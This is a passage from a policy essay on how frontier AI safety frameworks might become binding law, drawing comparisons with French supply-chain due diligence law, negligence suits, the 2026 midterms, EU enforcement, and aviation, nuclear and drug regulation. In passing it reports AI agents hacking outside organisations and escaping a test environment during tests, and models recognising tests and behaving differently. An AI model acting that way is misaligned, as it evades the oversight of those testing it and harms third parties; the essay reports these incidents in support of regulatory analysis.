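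Other states have asked for something in between. Florida sued OpenAI in June over harm to ChatGPT's users, and in September asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. That motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Eight more states sued in October, seeking an order against self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that those models are aligned with human values. Florida's proposed order would be the easiest for a court to supervise, because a judge can more easily check whether an outside overseer exists than whether a model is aligned with human values.

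### Can common practice define reasonable care?

Negligence law could give safety frameworks some force even against a company that never published one. Wildeford summarises the argument, drawing on a paper by Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung. Courts deciding whether a company was careless often look at what similar companies do. If developers regularly take a precaution against a recognised danger, and experts agree that it is sensible, the precaution can become best practice without being universal, and a company that skips it would then have to explain why.

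According to the paper, a developer might be liable if its carelessness in developing a model leads the model to create a destructive computer worm, if its system pursues a goal in a harmful way, or if it fails to put reasonable safeguards in place against misuse.

Suppose Alder, the invented AI developer, releases a model after only superficial tests, and a criminal uses it to write a worm that shuts down a hospital. The hospital could argue that a careful developer would have tried to draw out the model's full abilities, and cite the seven frameworks in METR's review that address this. Alder would reply that the other five do not mention it. The hospital would also have to prove that a better test would have revealed the model's ability to write the worm, and that Alder would then have acted on the result. The workers who sued Yves Rocher similarly had to link the company's failure to the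 harm they suffered.

Florida's case may bring the first ruling of this kind. Its ten counts include negligence and gross negligence, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. The state asks the court to find that OpenAI breached its duty of care to Florida consumers. But the claims concern ChatGPT's responses to users, so a ruling might have little bearing on weapons or loss of control.

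If an industry's common practice settled what counts as reasonable care, companies could protect one another by all doing very little. American courts have guarded against this since at least 1932, when a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports. Few tugs had them at the time, but the court decided that a whole industry can fall short of reasonable care. Common practice is therefore good evidence against a company that falls below it, but weaker protection for a company that only matches it.

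The bigger limitation is that nobody can sue for negligence until someone has been hurt, and a company that causes a large enough disaster will not be able to pay the damages.

### Voters, donors and a new coalition

French campaigners kept their proposal before parliament for more than three years, despite dropped prosecutions and Senate opposition. People pushing for AI rules have more money and public attention, but they have been campaigning for less time.

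Much of the money went into the US midterm elections of November 2026 through super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts if they do not coordinate with candidates. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) puts their AI-related spending at $72.3 million by 6 November. Groups favouring stricter rules spent $44.4 million, and groups opposing such rules spent $27.9 million, mainly through Leading the Future, a network that wants one federal law to replace state AI laws.

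*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that the industry's groups struggled to turn their money into victories. Two groups on the other side, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, opposed a total of eleven candidates, all of whom lost. Some of those candidates might have lost anyway, since Democrats won both houses by wide margins that year.

It is less clear how much voters cared. In an NBC exit poll cited by Gage, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Both can be true, since a voter may feel strongly about AI and choose the party they would have chosen anyway.

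The poll also combined two issues in one question. Voters opposed the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres. But people who object to a data centre near their homes may have no view on how developers should test models for biological weapons risks, and they may lose interest once they have blocked the building. Campaigners for safety frameworks therefore cannot count on all these voters for a long fight in Congress.

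That fight starts in January 2027, when the Democrats take control of Congress. Representative Lori Trahan, who sponsors the FRONTIER Act, argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026) that her party cannot wait until 2028. Hashim considers strong legislation much more likely than before. President Trump can still veto it, and Congress needs two thirds of both houses to override him. Hashim's early estimate gives the Democrats up to 56 senators and 261 representatives, so an override would need votes from at least 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives.

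Their opponents also have money left. Leading the Future received $75 million in three donations from investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and from OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna. That is well over twice what the opponents had spent on these races.

### Some companies want their rivals bound

Brockman gave that money to a network that opposes strict state laws, and in November he and Sam Altman proposed limits that every frontier developer should accept. These positions are compatible because a company can want its rivals to follow the same rules it does and still prefer those rules to be federal, uniform and fairly light. Nestlé behaved in much the same way in Switzerland.

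Lawsuits have given OpenAI another reason to ask for common rules. When Florida sought outside oversight of OpenAI's models, Pusateri said the company wanted policies for "the entire AI industry – not just one company". Similarly, French companies began to argue for a European law once they alone were subject to a national one. As a defendant, OpenAI has an obvious motive for saying this, but the French companies had one too, and their support was still useful.

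Antitrust law may also push developers to seek legislation. In September 2026 a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and Google of illegally coordinating to slow AI development, at the possible expense of paying subscribers (Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026)). Whatever the outcome, competitors who privately agree to hold back a product take a legal risk that they would avoid if a statute required the delay. Companies that want to slow down together therefore have a good reason to ask for a law.

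### Can regulators see inside the companies?

Frontier developers cannot easily leave the places that regulate them. Four of the five developers that the nonprofits are suing are headquartered in California, and all five sell to Europeans. When the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic questions this autumn, both answered.

The Commission's AI Office has been quick to use its powers. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after gaining those powers. Developers of the most advanced models had to answer extra questions. The office also set up channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to help with testing.

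In October it emerged that the EU AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, in which agents from both companies had hacked outside organisations. The office had first reviewed the companies' voluntary disclosures and found them insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reports that formal investigations could begin in December or January. The Commission would say only that it was assessing the replies.

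These cases could expose a gap in the EU's AI Act, which exempts research, because both incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risks, but some legal experts doubt that the act covers them. If those experts are right, the EU can control what developers sell in Europe but not what happens in their laboratories, where a model may already be dangerous. California's SB 53 does require developers to assess the risks of using models internally.

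California's case against OpenAI suggests that legal powers can uncover incidents the public has not heard about. Bonta served an investigative subpoena on the company at the end of September, and seven weeks later his complaint put the number of incidents at more than 80. If that figure is accurate, the public had heard about only a third of them. The fifth element of the test above is meant to catch this kind of difference by comparing public statements with internal records.

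### The case against hardening now

Some people who take the dangers seriously still think it is too early for detailed law. Wildeford points out that many of the harms are poorly studied and that the technologies for preventing them are immature. When companies try a practice voluntarily, they give legislators some evidence that a rule will work. He warns against repeating the experience of the US National Environmental Policy Act, under which full environmental reviews sometimes take more than four or five years. The act has delayed clean energy projects that would have helped the environment.

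New rules could also favour the companies that are already ahead. If testing and audits cost every developer $20 million a year, that would be 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion and 3.3% for one that earns $600 million. SB 53 exempts companies with revenue below $500 million from its heaviest duties, which protects start-ups but not companies just above the threshold. Leading the Future argues that regulation entrenches incumbents. Andreessen and Horowitz, who fund it, invest in younger companies and may well believe this. OpenAI's president also funds it, which is odder because OpenAI is one of the largest incumbents.

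The worry about immature methods is harder to answer, because developers' own experience supports it. For example, Anthropic's quick tests of biological knowledge can no longer show that a model is safe, so a statute that required them would now force companies to run them for no good reason.

But some duties go out of date more slowly. Requirements to keep records, report incidents honestly and let inspectors see unreleased models do not depend on which test is best this year. Objections to writing a particular method into law therefore have little force against these requirements, which most of the evidence in California's case against OpenAI concerns.

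If legislators write precise thresholds and tests into law, these will become outdated, but if the rules are vague, courts may refuse to punish anyone for breaking them, as the French Constitutional Council did in 2017. Legislators can instead leave the details to a regulator that updates them every year, and New York's new office will have some power to do this. That works only while the regulator has enough expert staff, and Germany's government removed BAFA's expert staff without needing a vote in parliament.

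## Where does the comparison between supply chains and AI fail?

The French act is short and leaves companies to write the plans and judges to fill in the detail. It worked because of features of supply chains that AI does not share, so it is not a good model for AI law, even for legislators who worry about writing outdated rules. AI differs from supply chains in at least six ways, though some of them make binding rules easier to justify than they were for clothing or cosmetics.

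### Harm that may leave nobody to compensate

Supply-chain campaigners could point to real victims, such as those of Rana Plaza, and the Paris court could determine what Yves Rocher owed particular workers. Some AI harms also have identifiable victims, such as the ChatGPT users in Florida's lawsuit, but the gravest risks are still forecasts. The International AI Safety Report, quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), describes an "evidence dilemma" in which rules based on limited evidence may prove useless, but waiting for strong evidence may leave it too late to act.

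*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned after his veto, correctly argues that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause extensive harm. But physicists can calculate what a bomb will do, while experts still disagree considerably about how likely an AI system is to escape human control.

Compensation also deters less when the harm is enormous. Suppose a factory supplying Tarn, the invented shirt company, lacks a fire exit, which creates a 1% chance each year that Tarn will owe €10 million after a fire. Tarn's expected cost is €100,000 a year, so it saves money by spending €20,000 on an exit.

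Now suppose a model built by Alder, the invented AI developer, has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion. A safeguard that removes this risk costs $500 million and saves society an expected $10 billion. But Alder is worth only $20 billion and cannot lose more than that, so its own expected loss is

0.01 × $20 billion = $200 million.

Alder comes out $300 million ahead by leaving the safeguard out, even if every court would hold it liable.

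The UN Guiding Principles partly account for irreversible harm. *Ten Insights From Other Domains That Inform Responsible AI Frameworks* (Allison-Hope, Kelley and colleagues, 2025) explains that companies should judge severity by how grave the harm is, how many people it affects and whether it can be put right. An irreversible global disaster would rank highest on all three, so the Principles' call for prevention carries over to AI, though their third pillar, remedy, mostly does not.

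AI safety laws may be easier to pass than supply chain laws, though. Bangladeshi garment workers could not vote in France, and unsafe factories in Dhaka did not endanger French deputies, whereas an AI catastrophe could harm voters, legislators and the developer's own staff. The scale of the harm therefore helps campaigners who want a law, but it also makes lawsuits a poor way to enforce it.

### A threshold that is hard to locate

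*Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (2026) describes human rights as one of the most developed and universally agreed bodies of law. A judge deciding whether a company may dismiss people for joining a union can consult conventions and decades of interpretation. Allison-Hope and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, recommend that AI frameworks use human rights as a ready-made list of risks. The list would help a developer decide which risks to consider, since a biological weapon plainly threatens the right to life, but it would not tell the developer which test result means a model is dangerous.

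Anthropic calls the range in which it cannot tell a "zone of ambiguity". A simplified example shows how a developer can end up there. Suppose experts think there is a 10% chance that a new model could help a novice make a biological weapon, and that every dangerous model passes a quick test of biological knowledge. If only 10% of harmless models pass too, a pass raises the chance of danger to

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.10) ≈ 53%.

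As models improve, more of the harmless ones pass. Once 90% of them do, a pass raises the chance only to

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.90) ≈ 11%.

The developer has learned almost nothing, and laboratory trials are too slow to fill the gap.

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, writes that tests can reveal an ability but cannot prove that a model lacks it. Some models can also recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. In research that Rost cites, models spotted tests with up to 80% accuracy. Factory managers deceive inspectors too, but an inspector can come back unannounced or talk to workers away from the factory.

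All this makes it harder to write a precise limit into law, but legislators can still decide who has the burden of proof. Anthropic says it applied stricter safeguards when it was unsure of the risk, and a statute could require every developer to do the same unless the developer showed that the risk was low. French campaigners wanted a similar reversal of the burden of proof but failed to secure it in 2015.

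With today's tests, hardly any leading developer could show that the risk was low, so nearly all would need the stricter safeguards. That may be acceptable for the risk from biological weapons, since Anthropic found the cost of its safeguards at that level reasonable. It would be much harder to accept at higher levels, where Anthropic thinks no company could provide the safeguards alone.

### Control that ends when the weights are public

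Tarn buys a small share of a mill's yarn and has never visited the mill. The European Commission acknowledges that companies struggle to get reliable information about their business partners, and Omnibus I allows for this. According to Clifford Chance, companies first look for harm using only information already reasonably available. They then give priority to their direct partners, and ask partners with fewer than 5,000 employees for information only as a last resort.

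Alder has no such difficulty with its own model. It trains the model, keeps the weights on its own computers, can test it at any time and can switch it off. The law can therefore require more of Alder than of Tarn. Deva would already hold companies responsible for results in their own operations, and before release nearly all the risk from a model arises within the developer's own operations. Of the six differences, this one gives the best reason for AI law to go beyond a duty of care.

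A developer does not fully control its model even before other businesses use it. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment. Control weakens further once other businesses use the model. Allison-Hope and colleagues note that a developer has more leverage over how it deploys a model itself than over where and when others deploy it.

If the developer publishes the weights, it loses most of the control it had left. Anyone can copy the model, remove its safeguards and run it privately. The European Commission's AI Office can order a company to withdraw a model from the market, but copies people have already downloaded would remain in use.

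Rules for models with public weights therefore have to take effect before release. California's SB 53 is weak on this point because it lets a developer publish its risk summary at the same time as the model. If readers then find a serious flaw in the assessment, it is too late for their warning to stop the release.

### Few companies to supervise, few to share the lobbying

The EU directive still covers companies in 1,447 corporate groups, a third of them headquartered outside the EU, according to SOMO's *Updated Datahub shows 1,400 corporate groups covered by weakened CSDDD*. By contrast, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that international rules for frontier AI could focus on five to ten companies. Training the largest models requires huge, visible data centres and a steady supply of chips that only a few manufacturers make, so a new competitor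 would be easy to notice.

Supervision is much easier when there are few companies to supervise. Under Germany's current act, each BAFA official would have to cover about 50 companies even if the agency filled all 101 of its supply-chain posts. If the AI Office had the 100 safety staff that the drafters of the EU Code asked for, and 15 companies to supervise, it would have between six and seven officials per company.

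But an industry with few companies can also organise against a rule more easily. Suppose a rule would cost an industry $3 billion a year, and a campaign against it would cost $50 million. If 3,000 companies split the cost of the rule equally, each pays $1 million a year, so none would fund the campaign alone. If five companies split it, each pays $600 million a year, and any one of them would gain from funding the whole campaign if it had better than a one in twelve chance of avoiding the first year's cost.

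*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) warns that concentrated industries also hire former regulators and influence how officials word the rules. Each company's choice also matters more in a concentrated industry. If Tarn refused to sign an industry code, few people outside the clothing trade would notice, whereas Meta's decision not to sign the EU Code left a major AI developer outside it. Concentration therefore helps regulators once a strict law exists, but makes such a law harder to pass.

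### Governments want the product

The US government treats frontier AI as a strategic asset, which no government does with Tarn's shirts. In June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the government issued an export order against the company that applied even to foreign nationals on Anthropic's staff, as *Anthropic is complying with a government order* (Chen, 2026) reports. According to *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026), the order forced Anthropic to shut down the models and came after officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards.

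Anthropic complied with the export controls on Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 but disputed the reasoning behind them. In *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Egan (2026), a former State Department legal adviser, describes the controls as "unprecedented". The Commerce Department lifted them on 30 June after a national security review, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that a day later the government still had not told Anthropic why it had imposed them, and that the Pentagon had earlier flagged the company as a supply-chain risk.

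A government that cares about a technology can evidently impose a binding order within days. But if the government had a threshold in mind, it did not tell Anthropic what the threshold was, so the company could not know how to avoid another order.

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* points out that the regulator itself can become the threat, and that a government's goals may not match those of safety. For example, under President Trump the federal AI safety institute became a centre for standards and innovation. California's SB 53 excludes the federal government's lawful activity from its definition of catastrophic risk.

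Governments' own interests will probably make some AI promises more likely to become law than others. A government that fears foreign spies has its own reasons to make developers protect their model weights. A duty to stop training is much less attractive to an administration that, as CSIS describes it, wants the United States to win a global race, particularly against China. French employers also argued that a due diligence law would help foreign rivals, but they were talking about jobs and investment. Legislators may find that argument harder to resist when it concerns national security.

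### Sixteen months is fast for a law and slow for AI

The EU plans to apply the CSDDD from 26 July 2029, 18 years after the Human Rights Council endorsed the Guiding Principles. AI companies made their safety pledges in Seoul in May 2024, and Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 into law 16 months later. This comparison exaggerates the difference in speed. The CSDDD needed the agreement of EU governments, while SB 53 covers one state, so the first national due diligence law is a fairer match for SB 53.

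| Step | Due diligence | Frontier safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Governments and companies back a voluntary standard | June 2011 | May 2024 |
| First statute based on it | March 2017, after almost 6 years | September 2025, after 16 months |
| First ruling on the quality of a company's plan | December 2023, after about 12½ years | None by early December 2026 |

California was still much faster than France. It also demanded less, since SB 53 mostly requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, which many of them already had. Senator Wiener could build on the debate over his earlier bill.

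The models changed even faster. When the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed SB 53 in September 2025, its examples of frontier models included OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Nine months later Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Developers also change models after release. According to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), they were already making small updates to the weights almost every week.

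If Alder released a major model every four months, it would have released four between the Seoul promise and SB 53, and 20 in the 80 months between the French act and the first ruling on a vigilance plan. French judges could fill gaps in the act because a postal company's subcontracting does not change completely in that time. But by the time a court ruled on Alder's tests for one model, the company might have stopped using both the model and the tests.

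The difference in speed therefore most weakens the case for copying France. Legislators can act quickly when companies already have frameworks, but courts will struggle to keep the law up to date. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes regulating the company instead of each model, so that the rules cover its testing, security and internal decisions whatever it builds next. This would help, although someone would still have to judge whether the latest tests were good enough.

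### Companies know their own risks best

Defenders of the comparison can accept all of this and still argue that due diligence laws and AI safety laws do the same job. Both make a company manage risks that it understands better than any regulator. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) calls this approach management-based regulation. The company has to identify its risks, write a plan, carry it out, monitor the results and correct what fails, and regulators or auditors can check its work. The leash in the title stands for rules that leave a company room to choose its path, which a guardrail would fix in advance, but that require continuing oversight.

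Coglianese and Crum recommend this approach for AI because the technology is varied and changes quickly. Governments already use it for food safety and toxic pollution, where factories differ too much for one set of detailed rules. The research they cite found lower toxic air pollution in US states that required factories to plan how to prevent it, and fewer foodborne illnesses after food companies had to write hazard plans. Responsible Care also asked chemical companies to follow management practices, but two studies found no benefit. One difference is that the planning laws were binding, although none of these studies compared them directly with Responsible Care.

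The evidence from food and pollution may not apply to the worst AI risks, however. If a food company's plan fails, customers soon fall ill, and a chemical plant can measure its emissions, so both can learn from small failures. An AI developer may learn something from near misses, but it cannot rely on observed outcomes to find out whether its plan would prevent an engineered pandemic.

The claim that companies know their risks best is also weaker for AI than it sounds. Anthropic probably knew more about its models than any regulator did, but it could not tell whether they had crossed the threshold it had set. Even a company that understands a risk may prefer to describe its procedures rather than reduce the risk, as Deva warned about due diligence.

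In addition to plans, Coglianese and Crum would allow outside audits, closer monitoring of companies with bad records, and even a requirement that a regulator approve the plan. They also accept fixed rules for dangers that regulators understand well. Their argument about variety applies to all AI, from film recommendations to robot deliveries, whereas frontier AI laws cover a short list of catastrophes. Fixed limits may therefore be more practical for frontier models than for AI in general.

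The reply justifies making companies write and follow plans, even when the science is young and the products keep changing. It gives much less reason to expect those plans to become adequate, as French plans slowly did through victims' complaints and judges' rulings. For AI, a regulator with access to the models would have to get most of the plans' flaws corrected before anyone is hurt. The reply also does not help when the government wants the product more than it wants the safeguards.

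### What aviation, nuclear power and medicines do better

Aviation is a better guide than supply chains to checking AI companies before a disaster. Regulators require independent certification of each aircraft type and checks throughout its working life, according to *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026). Companies must also report incidents, and authorities share the reports so that others can learn from them. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation* (2025) says that rules like these helped improve aviation safety more than 1,000-fold, though better engines and instruments must explain part of the improvement.

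Nuclear power is a suitable comparison for harm that a company could never pay for. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Nuclear liability laws often make the plant's operator responsible for accidents, cap what it owes, and require insurance or a government guarantee. A cap alone would not make Alder more careful, but an insurer with billions at stake has a reason to inspect before anything goes wrong. Nuclear operators also have to show that certain risks stay below set limits, so the burden of proof is on them.

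**Medical regulation** offers a way to deal with uncertainty and change. Manufacturers must provide evidence of safety before they sell a drug, then keep looking for side effects that the trials missed. For medical devices that use AI, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can agree in advance which changes a manufacturer may make without another review. Rost considers this the best feature of the FDA's system. By early 2025 the agency had authorised more than 1,250 AI devices, but none that used generative AI, so nobody has tried approving changes in advance for anything like a frontier model.

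None of these industries shows how to solve the problem of measuring AI. Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and detect traces of uranium. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) observes that people disagree more about what an AI test should measure than about what makes an aircraft airworthy or a clinical trial successful. Some of the works Hatz reviews therefore propose that inspectors monitor chips, which they can see and count. Counting chips could show how much computing power a company has, but not what its models can do.

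Published model weights have no good precedent either. Regulators can ground an aircraft, recall a medicine or shut down a reactor, but they cannot recall model weights that thousands of people have already copied.
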